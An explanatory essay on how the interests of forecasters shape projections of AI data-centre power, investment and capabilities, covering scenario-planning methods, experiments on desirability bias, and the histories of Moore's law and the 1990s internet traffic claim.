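# How interests shape forecasts of AI compute, investment and capabilities, and whether scenario methods help

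## What separates a forecast, a scenario and a wish

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) deal mostly with how much computing power, or compute, the industry will run, how much companies will spend on the chips and data centres behind it, and when AI systems will reach some stated level of ability. Governments, electricity companies and investors base large decisions on these forecasts. Many of the forecasters gain if others believe them. Chipmakers sell more chips, AI companies raise more money, utilities win approval for new power stations, and campaigners get attention for a danger that worries them. Scenario planning is meant to offer some protection, because it sets out several possible futures instead of the one somebody prefers. The method came out of American military research in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. An interest does not make a forecast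 wrong, and before judging whether it has biased one, it helps to know whether the statement is a forecast, a scenario or a wish.

### One assumption, three futures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the world's AI data centres would have needed about 30 gigawatts (30 billion watts) of electrical power at the end of 2025 if all their chips had run at full power at once. It based this figure on chip sales, not measured power use. Its staff estimated how many AI chips five large manufacturers had sold since 2022, multiplied the number of each type by its maximum rated power, and multiplied again by 2.5 to account for cooling, networking and the rest of the building.

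Now project it forward. If capacity starts at P₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it is P₀ × gᵗ. With P₀ = 30 GW:

| Growth per year (g) | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 times | 38 GW | 59 GW | 92 GW |
| 1.6 times | 48 GW | 123 GW | 315 GW |
| 2.2 times | 66 GW | 319 GW | 1,546 GW |

The rows differ only in g. After one year the top figure is less than twice the bottom one, but after five years it is 17 times as large. A forecaster who picks a wrong g, or a convenient one, looks only slightly off for the first year or so, while companies are already committing money based on the 2030 column.

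Each rate is close to one from a respectable source. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) projects that the power use of AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, or grow about 1.25 times a year. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim of the research institute RAND, whose work is cited in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), projected growth from 21 GW in 2025 to as much as 327 GW in 2030, or about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI measured the rate of 2.2 for the largest individual training runs, and the whole stock of machines need not grow as fast. Applied to the whole stock, that rate gives a power demand about 13 times the 120 GW that all of US industry consumed on average in 2025.

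Even the phrase "if the trend continues" can hide a choice of growth rate. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that data-centre power requirements have roughly doubled every year, and also that US AI data centres could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. These can't be the same trend. If half of the 30 GW were in the United States, five years of doubling would bring US capacity to 480 GW by the end of 2030, while reaching 100 GW would require it to grow by a factor of only about 1.46 a year.

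The starting level matters much less than the growth rate, because an error in the rate compounds each year while an error in the start changes the result only in proportion. *Data center demands*, by the consultancy McKinsey, puts AI demand at 44 GW in 2025 and 156 GW in 2030, which is growth of about 1.29 times a year. The same growth from 30 GW, about a third lower, gives 106 GW in 2030, also about a third lower.

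### Four things a number can be

The middle figure, 315 GW, is a projection if it is only the capacity that would result from growth by a factor of 1.6 a year for five years, with no claim that this growth will happen. It becomes a forecast when somebody states that they expect it, either as a best estimate or with a probability. It can also be part of a scenario, a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, in which customers pay for AI agents, turbine makers expand their factories and grid operators speed up connections. It is a target if somebody intends to build that much capacity. A press release seldom makes clear which of the four is meant.

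Demographers faced this problem long before AI. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, described a division of responsibility between statistical agencies and their readers. The agency vouches only that it correctly worked out the consequences of its assumptions, and the reader bears the blame for treating the result as a forecast. But readers want to know the future, and when a table includes a medium estimate, they can easily take it as what will happen. The agency can later disown that reading. Keyfitz also objected to readers choosing the variant whose numbers they like, since they might as well choose among random numbers.

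In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario" and found more agreement than the field's complaints about confusion suggest. A scenario concerns the future and the outside forces at work in it, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. A single story about the future, however detailed, fails the last condition.

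Plausible means that something could happen, given what people know. Probable means that it is more likely than the alternatives. Desirable means that somebody wants it, and one has to ask who. The economist G. L. S. Shackle formalized the difference between plausible and probable, and Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* proposes using his theory for scenario work. Probabilities over a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 1, so anyone who thinks of a new outcome has to take probability away from the old ones. Shackle instead asked people how surprised they would be if an outcome occurred, on a scale from zero to complete astonishment. Those scores need not add up to a fixed total, so a planner can rate 92 GW, 315 GW and some other possibility all at zero surprise, then add another without changing those ratings.

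In practice people blur plausibility and probability. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated scenario exercise on further waves of coronavirus and on the British housing market. They asked for extreme values that were still "probable", still "plausible", or "surprising". The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, while "surprising" drew out more extreme ones. A follow-up analysis found that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. The participants were individuals in an experiment, not a corporate planning team working together for months. If the result carries over, teams that aim for plausible futures may explore no further than they would have with probabilities, and readers may take "plausible" to mean "likely". A publisher with an interest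 can exploit that misreading without writing a false sentence. A team can build stories on plausibility and then attach probabilities to them, although scenario schools have often treated the two as alternatives.

Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort studies of the future by the question that the user wants answered, with two types under each:

- Predictive studies ask what will happen. A forecast follows the likely development, and a what-if study follows from some specified event, such as a trade embargo on chips.
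- Exploratory studies ask what can happen, either to outside forces that the user does not control or as a consequence of the user's own possible actions.
- Normative studies start from a wanted outcome and ask how to reach it, either by adjusting the present system or by transforming it when its structure stands in the way.

They count predictions as scenarios because many practitioners do, while admitting that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who did much to establish the term in the 1960s, would have objected. They also allow several types of scenario in one study. That is reasonable for a research team, but readers may not notice when the study moves from what could happen to what its sponsor hopes will happen.

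### How an interest gets into a forecast

There are four routes, and only one of them requires lying.

In desirability bias, people sincerely judge an outcome more likely because they want it. Someone who has spent ten years at a data-centre company and invested most of their savings in it might forecast growth of 1.8 times a year from the same evidence that leads an outsider to forecast 1.5. Psychologists have looked for this effect in experiments, with mixed results. Optimism bias, which is excessive hope about the outcome of one's own plans, is closely related.

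Strategic misrepresentation means stating a forecast one does not believe because it brings a benefit. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, considers it the most significant bias in very large projects. He sums it up in a formula: underestimated costs plus overestimated benefits equals funding. Some of the evidence is testimony. A senior consultant told him about asking an engineer why the cost estimates were always too low, and the engineer answered that nothing would be built if they used the true figures.

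Flyvbjerg took decades of overruns in the same direction as a sign of deception, since honest experts would have learned from them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo replied in *Harvard Business Review* in 2003 that one cannot assume experts learn from their own mistakes, let alone from other people's. Kahneman and Flyvbjerg later agreed that both self-deception and deceit operate, and that deceit plays a larger part as the stakes and the organisational pressure rise. By that rule, one would expect a good deal of misrepresentation in forecasts for AI data centres that cost billions of dollars. But this is a starting presumption, not a finding about any particular company. A long run of errors in one direction is consistent with either self-deception or deceit, and telling them apart requires evidence of what the forecaster privately believed, such as an internal memo with a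 lower number.

Selection can bias a group's forecasts even when every member is honest. If a hundred analysts make honest guesses at g, scattered around 1.5, those who guess near 2 might start data-centre companies, raise funds and speak at conferences, while those who guess near 1.2 work on something else. A journalist who then surveys "the industry" will hear an average well above 1.5. The same happens among campaigners, because people who think a danger is large are more likely to campaign against it.

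The remaining route is the choice of which assumption, range and base case to show. The base case is the scenario that the publisher invites readers to treat as the expected one. According to the US National Academies, population agencies usually choose their high and low variants to bracket what they consider likely, and leave users to decide which assumptions to believe. Whoever chooses the range therefore also chooses its middle. A forecaster who shows growth rates of 1.25, 1.4 and 1.6 has a middle case of 161 GW in 2030, while one who shows 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2 has a middle case of 743 GW. The arithmetic in both tables is correct, and both contain 315 GW, as the high case in the first and the low case in the second.

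Some forecasts also help to bring about what they predict, and these are called self-fulfilling. If a chipmaker forecasts 315 GW, and utilities, banks and cloud companies believe it enough to order turbines, lend money and reserve chips, capacity may well approach 315 GW. The forecaster will then look accurate partly because the forecast influenced the outcome. The usual example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would double steadily, because chipmakers used it as a planning target. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a predicted shortage prompts enough building to avoid it, or a warning leads people to avert the danger.

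### The Shell method, step by step

The best-known attempt to discipline all this is intuitive logics, a style of scenario planning that grew out of Pierre Wack's work at Shell. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), Shell's planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s that ranged from oil-producing states restricting supply to continued growth with no crisis. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leadership had already worked through a similar scenario. Derbyshire credits the exercise with Shell's decision to cut production capacity while rivals were left with too much. Practitioners always tell this story, but Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that the popular literature mostly reports successes, because consultants have little reason to write up their failures.

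The procedure has since settled into a standard form with eight stages. Here is how it might go for an electricity company that wonders about AI:

1. The team fixes a focal question. How much AI data-centre demand should the company prepare for by 2030?
2. It lists driving forces: chip supply, waiting times for transformers and gas turbines, energy use per AI task, what customers will pay for AI, interest rates, local opposition.
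3. It links the forces into clusters of cause and effect, each of which leads to one outcome. Transformer supply, planning rules and local opposition together determine how long a new site waits for a grid connection. At this stage nobody states whether the wait gets longer or shorter.
4. For each cluster it writes down the two most extreme outcomes that it still finds plausible, say a wait of nine months and a wait of seven years.
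5. It ranks the clusters by how uncertain their outcomes are and how strongly they affect the focal question, and keeps the top two. Suppose these are the connection wait and the revenue from AI.
6. It crosses the two in a two-by-two grid: short wait and high revenue, short wait and low revenue, and so on.
7. It describes conditions in each of the four quadrants.
8. It writes a narrative for each quadrant that explains how the world got there.

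Many teams then add warning signs, observable events that would show early which story is coming true. Cancelled turbine orders might be one here.

Several of these steps ought to keep wishes out. In Stage 4, the team has to describe an outcome that none of them wants as carefully as the welcome one. The ranking in Stage 5 is based on uncertainty and impact, not preference. Wright and colleagues explain that the sponsoring organisation is not an actor in the narratives, so the electricity company can't improve a bad quadrant by writing itself a clever strategy. Facilitators may bring in "remarkable people", outsiders with expert knowledge or unconventional views, to challenge the team. By choosing warning signs, the team also commits in advance to what would count as evidence against the scenario it prefers.

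A sponsor can still steer almost every stage. The sponsor sets the focal question, and "how much demand should we prepare for?" presupposes that there will be demand. The sponsor also usually decides whom to invite. Wright and colleagues note that the basic method does nothing to offset differences in status, so junior staff may keep unpopular views to themselves, which matters most in the ranking at stage 5.

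The ranking also means that anything the team leaves off the two axes can end up the same in all four futures. If the axes are connection wait and chip supply, every quadrant may rest on the unstated assumption that customers will keep paying for AI. The scenarios then look diverse but share the assumption on which the result depends, and the 2030 figure still depends on g as it did before.

Interests can also shape how a scenario is written. Detail makes a story more convincing, but each added detail makes it less probable. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is 33%. A sponsor who spends ten pages on one quadrant and two on each of the others has chosen a base case without saying so.

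One remedy is formal dissent, in which a subgroup plays devil's advocate against each story, or two subgroups build rival accounts and then argue. Wright and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which participants rated such methods above ordinary consensus discussion for the quality of the result and the questioning of assumptions. These ratings don't show whether the decisions were any better. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence on whether scenario planning counters bias at all as mixed.

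### A school that starts from preference

*La prospective*, the French approach to scenarios that Gaston Berger founded and Michel Godet developed, openly builds the desired future into its method. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* labels it preference-based, intuitive logics plausibility-based, and a third, mostly American school probability-based. The third school extrapolates trends and adjusts them for possible events. The labels oversimplify a little, since Wright and colleagues say *la prospective* also seeks the most probable scenarios, using quantitative models and expert consultants, and produces a single normative scenario of an ideal future in certain applications.

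The French argument for including preferences is that organisations can influence the future. Godet wanted them to act on it as well as react to it and prepare for it, and for that they need to know where they want to go. A government does nothing wrong if it decides what it wants from AI in 2035 and works backwards to the power lines it must approve this year. It has stated its goal openly, and others can argue with it. But readers can mistake that goal for a forecast if someone quotes the 2035 figure without the sentence that introduced it as a goal. If an intuitive-logics team lets its hopes influence its choice of axes, the problem is harder to see, because the team has said it left its hopes out.

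### What would count as evidence of bias

If a chipmaker forecasts 315 GW for 2030 and the outcome is 150 GW, an interested party has made a large error, but the error alone is not evidence of bias. Næss and Andersen's *Forecasting inaccuracies* gives rival explanations for bad traffic forecasts: unexpected events, technical problems, optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. Unexpected events and technical problems affect honest and dishonest forecasters alike.

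What one needs is a disinterested forecast of the same quantity, made at the same time. Call the interested forecast I, the disinterested one D and the outcome A. Then

I/A = (I/D) × (D/A)

The first factor is the interested party's error relative to the outsider's, and the second is the error the outsider made too. If the outsider had forecast 300 GW, the chipmaker's overestimate of 2.1 times splits into 1.05 × 2.0, and both forecasters shared nearly all of the error. If the outsider had forecast 160 GW, it splits into 1.97 × 1.07, and the chipmaker's interest becomes a serious possible explanation. If the outcome were instead 330 GW, the chipmaker would have been closer in either case, possibly because companies see order books that outsiders don't. A gap between I and D can therefore reflect better information as easily as bias, and only the outcome can help to tell which. One pair of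 forecasts is weak evidence, but a run of pairs in which the interested party keeps missing in the direction of its interest, by more than the outsider does, would be real evidence of bias.

It is hard to find an interested and a disinterested forecast of the same quantity. The IEA counts the electricity that data centres consume, while Epoch AI counts the power that chips would need at full load, and McKinsey's 2025 figure is nearly 50% higher than Epoch AI's, so forecasts that seem to disagree may be measuring different things. Disinterest is also a matter of degree, since independent researchers have funders and reputations and like attention. They may also take their growth rates from company announcements, in which case the ratio of the interested forecast to the disinterested one (I/D) is close to 1 and hides any bias in the announcements. Self-fulfilling forecasts are even harder to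 assess, because they pass the test by helping to bring about the outcome they predict. Assessing them requires checking whether paying customers fill the data centres, not just whether the data centres exist.

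## Experiments on wishful thinking in forecasts and scenario exercises

Past forecasts rarely show whether hope raised a forecast or whether the forecaster went into the business because of what they already expected. Experiments can separate these explanations because the experimenter decides which outcome each participant wants.

### Whether wanting something makes it seem likelier

Outside the laboratory, people's hopes and expectations usually match. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Herbert Hoover's expected their candidate to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite this survey but don't accept it as evidence of desirability bias, because some voters may have backed the candidate they already thought would win, and what voters knew about a candidate may have shaped both their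 preference and their prediction.

Their review therefore included only studies in which the experimenter varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no real control over it. They found just 17 reports. Most used games of chance, following a 1951 experiment in which children drew from packs of cards after learning what share of the cards had pictures. Drawing a picture won a point with one pack and lost a point with another. When only 10% of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Undergraduates in a 1953 repeat were much less hopeful. Across all the packs, 61% expected the winning card and 48% the losing one.

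Krizan and Windschitl left out the children's result as an outlier and pooled 12 samples with 841 participants. The odds that people would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it as when they didn't. In a group where half would predict an outcome they didn't want, about 69% would predict it if they wanted it.

The effect disappeared when experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead of a prediction. Across nine samples with 286 participants, the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.12. One likely reason is that someone who knows that half the cards are marked can answer "50%" whatever they hope for. If they have to predict whether a marked card will come up, the odds favor neither answer, so they can guess the one they want. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) call this biased guessing,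 and the five experiments they ran to test it in *The desirability bias in predictions* supported it.

Experiments on competitions and markets are more relevant to AI forecasts than experiments with cards, because the odds of a given AI revenue in 2030 can't be calculated like the odds of drawing a card. There were only seven such experiments, and Krizan and Windschitl could pool five of them, with 409 participants. They found that wanting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by 0.20 standard deviations. If experts' estimates for some event in 2030 had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that would be a shift of 3 points. The other two experiments found no effect but were reported in too little detail to include, so 0.20 is probably a little high.

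The results also varied a lot. In two dart-throwing experiments, people assigned to arbitrary teams rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In a trivia contest, participants were too optimistic about their teammate in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, with no bias overall. In the experiment closest to a financial forecast, one group would get a ticket for a $75 lottery if the Dow Jones index moved by at least 20 points in a week, and another would get one if it did not. The groups' probability estimates did not differ systematically. However, the experimenters had also promised $20 to the most accurate participant, and participants' comments suggested that this might have limited their wishful thinking.

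Later studies strengthened the case for the bias. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, collected weekly predictions from American football fans over a whole season, with rewards for accuracy and plenty of feedback. The fans were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. According to *Not by desire alone*, this study and others that offered up to $50 for accuracy, or assigned the desired outcome at random, have eased the doubts that the 2007 review raised. The football result is discouraging for AI forecasters because the fans found out every week whether they had been right, while someone forecasting compute in 2030 may wait years for a single answer.

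Applying these effect sizes to the head of an AI company would still be questionable. Krizan and Windschitl excluded outcomes that people can influence, because a runner who wants to win may train harder and so have a better chance. An executive who wants a 5 GW data centre can likewise make it more likely by raising money and ordering turbines. The experiments fit an investor or analyst who can't influence the outcome. They also give some reason to ask forecasters for probabilities instead of a single year or figure, although the advantage of probabilities was clearest where participants already knew the odds.

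### Correcting a panel for what it wants

A Delphi survey asks a panel of experts for anonymous estimates, shows them a summary of the group's answers, and lets them revise their estimates over several rounds. This removes some of the social pressure of a meeting, but the experts may still hope for the same outcome. In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) analysed six such studies. Experts systematically gave higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The gap shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear.

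Ecken and colleagues proposed a correction that analysts can apply after the survey. Each expert rates both how probable and how desirable each development is. The analyst estimates how much the probabilities rise with desirability, then adjusts them towards what the experts would presumably have said had they been neutral. A simple linear version would be

adjusted p = p − b × (d − d₀)

where p is an expert's probability, d is the same expert's desirability rating, d₀ is the neutral rating, and b is the rise in probability that goes with one more step of desirability.

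For example, two people might estimate the probability that "AI data-centre capacity will triple by 2030" and rate its desirability from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. If b is 6 percentage points per point of desirability, a chip investor who gives the statement 75% and a desirability of 5 has an adjusted forecast of 75 − 6 × 2 = 63%. A local campaigner who gives it 50% and a desirability of 2 has an adjusted forecast of 50 + 6 = 56%. The adjustment reduces their disagreement from 25 percentage points to 7, and the remaining gap presumably reflects something other than what they want.

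The correction is right only if b measures the effect of desire alone, so it faces the same objection as the 1932 election survey. Experts may favour a technology because they have good evidence that it works, and that evidence is also a reason to expect it to succeed. If half of b comes from such knowledge, the investor's figure should fall only to 69%, and the full correction discards useful information. The experts' preferences weren't randomly assigned, so we can't tell from the survey alone how much of b comes from desire and how much from knowledge.

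The correction is also hard to apply when a panel has a strong common preference, which is when Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer most. If every panellist rates a development's desirability at 5, there is no neutral expert to compare them with, and the analyst has to estimate b from other developments, which may differ in how likely they really are. A panel drawn entirely from AI companies could easily be in this position. The correction also relies on experts being honest about what they want, so a forecaster who knowingly inflates a number can defeat it by claiming to be neutral.

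The adjustment is still a useful check because it reveals the panel's preferences. If it barely changes the result, readers can worry less about wishful thinking that differs between panellists. If it moves the median from 70% to 55%, they have a reason to look for experts with different interests before spending money based on the forecast.

### How four stories can turn 20% into 48%

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how scenario exercises affect the probabilities experts assign. The book is best known for its forecasting record, which covers about 28,000 predictions by some 280 experts on around 60 countries, according to Wright and Goodwin's *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*. In his experiments, experts imagined several possible futures, including some for Canada and Japan, and judged how likely each was. As they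 broke broad possibilities into more specific stories, their probabilities rose, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1.

To see how this can happen, suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance to a fall in AI investment over the next three years and 80% to no fall. A facilitator then asks for separate stories about how a fall might come about, worded so that no two can both be true:

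| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall led by disappointing revenue | | 12% |
| Fall led by a credit squeeze | | 12% |
| Fall led by power shortages | | 12% |
| Fall led by new regulation | | 12% |
| Any fall | 20% | 48% |
| No fall | 80% | 80% |
| Total | 100% | 128% |

If the original 20% was right, the four stories should average 5%, so 12% for each is too high, even though it looks modest. The analyst considered each story separately, found it easy to picture, and gave it 12% without lowering the probability of anything else.

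The probabilities add up to 128%, so at least one must be wrong, but the total doesn't show which. The analyst may have overlooked ways investment could fall and set 20% too low, in which case the exercise helped and the 80% should come down. Dividing every estimate by 1.28 brings the total to 100% and puts the chance of a fall at 37.5%, nearly double the original figure, but this result still depends on which outcome was split into stories. If the facilitator had instead split "no fall" into four stories at 30% each and left the fall at 20%, the total would have been 140%, and rescaling to 100% would have put the chance of a fall at about 14%. A sponsor who wants readers to expect a boom can therefore ask for several detailed boom scenarios and only one slump scenario.

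The scenario exercises most affected the open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called foxes. He contrasted them with hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea. Foxes did better in ordinary forecasting, as LeCompte's review of the book, *Expert Political Judgment*, also reports. But in the scenario exercises, their willingness to entertain many possibilities led them to find too many of the stories believable. Hedgehogs more readily dismissed stories that clashed with their theory, so their probabilities added up better, but the exercise also did less to open their minds.

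A single detailed story can also seem more likely than it is, especially when each event appears to cause the next. Wright and Goodwin suggest writing several scenarios with different causal chains, since a rival story may weaken confidence in the first. That may well work, but in Tetlock's experiments, forecasters who considered several scenarios gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%, so the probabilities would need correcting afterwards.

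It is easy to teach forecasters to make their probabilities add up. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock later helped to lead, trained volunteers in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the training took less than an hour a year. The scenario version covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases, but forecasters were also told to check that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Evidence that teaching people about their biases helps is generally weak, and Collins considers the project's training a rare exception. Unlike participants in the usual scenario workshop, though, these volunteers had to commit to probabilities that would later be scored.

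### Scenarios and real investments

Few researchers have tested scenario planning on people who make the decisions it is meant for. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, say that essentially no data of this kind existed before a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, whose subjects were MBA students. After working with scenarios, the students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market share, which suggests they had become less confident. A 1996 experiment by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group in their 50-year forecasts of variables such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about the quantities they were forecasting, so either difference might explain the conflicting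 results.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in workshops at three US transport agencies. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, and their advice was to inform the agencies' plans for the next 30 years. A few days before each workshop, they stated whether the agency should make certain investments, such as roads, rail lines and ports, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one scenario, balancing the mix of organisations in each group. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario, gave points to useful investments and vetoed wasteful ones. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the results. Participants answered the original questions again after each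 stage.

Many participants changed their minds, but average confidence barely changed. At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last. At an ocean port, 69% of 285 judgements changed, while mean confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814.

The particular scenario the experts were given explained at least part of the change in their judgements. At the port, 47% of the judgements that had changed after the morning session were more favourable to the investment, and 53% were less favourable. The favourable share was 63% for investments that the group had found useful in its scenario, and the unfavourable share was 69% for those it had found wasteful. Some of this may be the experts staying consistent, because they had just voted on the same investments. Even so, if a day spent on one scenario can shift experienced planners in its direction,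 whoever chooses the scenario has some influence over the plan. That is a reason for caution when a publisher issues scenarios one at a time.

Experts who were certain at the start changed their judgements less often. At the port, 37% of their judgements changed after one scenario, compared with 71% overall. They may have discounted scenarios that contradicted them, but they were also already at the top of the confidence scale and could not become more certain. If they did discount those scenarios, a slump scenario will have the least effect on executives who are certain that there will be no slump.

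The third workshop, at a federal agency, produced the result most favourable to scenario planning. Twenty-seven experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. After they had seen several scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for a considerably more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. Phadnis and colleagues report these changes as highly significant. But their test treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although each expert had supplied 13 of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. None of the three workshops had a control group, so a day of ordinary discussion might have produced the same shift.

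### Better preparation as the goal

Many scenario practitioners would say that most of these tests measure the wrong thing, because practitioners don't promise better probabilities. Wright and Goodwin recommend the method for unique or rare events, where nobody can check whether a probability is any good, because the method doesn't require one. Arie de Geus, who worked on planning at Shell, described the aim as "changing minds, not making plans". On this view, a company that has thought through a fall in AI investment will recognise one sooner and have some response ready, whether it first put the probability at 10% or 40%. Wright and colleagues' examples of preparation include get-out clauses in contracts and spare resources for unforeseen demands.

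This is a fair answer to part of the evidence. People sometimes fail to act on disasters they had the information to foresee, and Wright and Goodwin note that those with vested interests may obstruct preventive action. A vivid scenario can make such a threat harder to deny. The federal agency's move towards flexible strategies is also the kind of benefit practitioners claim, although a small study without a control group can't establish that benefit.

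But preparation costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires a judgment about probabilities. Suppose an electricity company can pay $30 million for a contract that lets it cancel a gas plant, and that cancelling would save $150 million if AI investment fell. The contract is worth buying, on average, only if the chance of a fall is above 20%. At the analyst's original 20%, the company just breaks even. At the 37.5% that came out of the scenario exercise, the expected saving is about $56 million, nearly twice the contract's price. The company's decision depends on the probability even if nobody writes one down. The practitioners' reply therefore works best for precautions that are cheap or useful in nearly every future, and is of limited use for a multibillion-dollar power station.

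Leaving probabilities out of the instructions doesn't stop people from thinking in terms of them either, since participants in the simulated exercise by Derbyshire and colleagues understood "plausible" in much the same way as "probable". *Behaving Optimistically* describes five studies in which researchers varied how desirable an uncertain outcome was and measured how people prepared for it, instead of what they said they expected. It concludes that desirability can bias people's preparations too.

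Clients may also have unwelcome forecasts removed before anyone has prepared for them. Hines, a scenario practitioner who also teaches futures studies, writes that clients have often asked his team to take out forecasts they considered too negative, and that many of those forecasts later came true. He gives no count, and people tend to remember the warnings that turned out to be right. He sets out the possible futures first and only then asks which one the client would prefer. This separates the two questions, but the client usually pays for the exercise and may still press for forecasts to be removed.

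## Moore's law and the internet traffic forecasts of the 1990s

Nobody can score most AI forecasts for 2030 yet, but two older computing forecasts have known outcomes. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In the late 1990s telecoms companies and their bankers told investors that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The people behind both claims stood to gain if others believed them. Moore's forecast came true. Anyone who used the traffic claim to project three years ahead would have got a figure more than 200 times too high.

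### Moore's law

Moore's forecast was part of a sales pitch. In 1965 most integrated circuits went into expensive machines such as Minuteman missiles, and he wanted to persuade readers of a trade magazine that the technology would make electronics cheap. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, he recalled noticing that complexity was doubling each year and extending the line from about 60 components to about 64,000. He had three data points, according to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001). Asked whether he had really believed the trend would last ten years, Moore said he had no feeling for its precision, which his argument didn't need. The forecast held, although nothing in his method separated what was likely from what his employer, Fairchild, wanted.

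In 1975 Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, lowered the rate to a doubling every two years, which gives 32-fold growth in a decade instead of about 1,000-fold. He denied ever having said the often-quoted 18 months, which would give about 100-fold.

By 1997 Moore thought his law had become, in one respect, "a self-fulfilling prophecy". A chipmaker that expects its rivals to double density in two years has to plan to do the same or lose its customers. His example was the Japanese memory industry. Once its managers had seen the capacity of memory chips quadruple with each generation, they knew what to build next and became formidable competitors.

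No chipmaker could keep up with Moore's law alone, because each generation of chips needed new materials and manufacturing equipment from other companies. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, a 2020 history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, attributes to this dependence the decision by Moore and his closest associates to promote the law so heavily and set up national and then international technology roadmaps. Toolmakers could use the shared schedule to see when the industry would need their next machines. Moore said that the people who drew up the roadmaps started from the existing curve and tried to get companies to commit the money to stay on it, and that each company then tried to get ahead. The forecast had become a target, and Intel, which did the most to promote it, dominated the industry until the mid-2010s.

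The effort was expensive. Moore put Intel's research budget for 1997 at about $2.5 billion and the whole industry's at $20 billion to $30 billion. Nobody can tell how much slower progress would have been without the law, because there was no chip industry unaware of it to use as a comparison. Other technologies give some idea of what a shared target can do. Coffman and Odlyzko note that the density of magnetic disks doubled about every two and a half years from 1956 to 1991, so steady exponential progress was not unique to chips. But batteries improved very slowly, and a battery roadmap copied from the chip industry would probably have failed.

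Physics and cost eventually slowed progress in chips too, although Intel still had every reason to want the old pace. Moore had warned in 1997 that transistors were getting small enough for the size of atoms to matter, and that a new factory cost more than $2.5 billion, although he saw no shortage of capital. In the mid-2000s heat stopped chipmakers from raising clock speeds as quickly as before, so they put more processor cores on each chip instead. Intel acknowledged in 2015 that each doubling was taking about two and a half years, and its next generation of chips arrived years late. The most advanced factories came to cost well over $10 billion, and only Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC kept building them for leading-edge processors. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016.

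### Where the 100-day doubling came from

The traffic claim came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telecoms company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry data between regions. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article by Dreazen, traces the claim's first formal appearance to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, that the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in April 1998, citing the Inktomi paper in a footnote. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, also repeated it.

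Other accounts date the claim earlier. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an industry association that traced it to a WorldCom press release of February 1997, and a history published by Optica, the optics society, names a WorldCom report from 1996. All of these accounts identify WorldCom as the source. An investor who checked the Commerce Department's figure against the FCC's would have learned that they agreed, but not that both came only from WorldCom.

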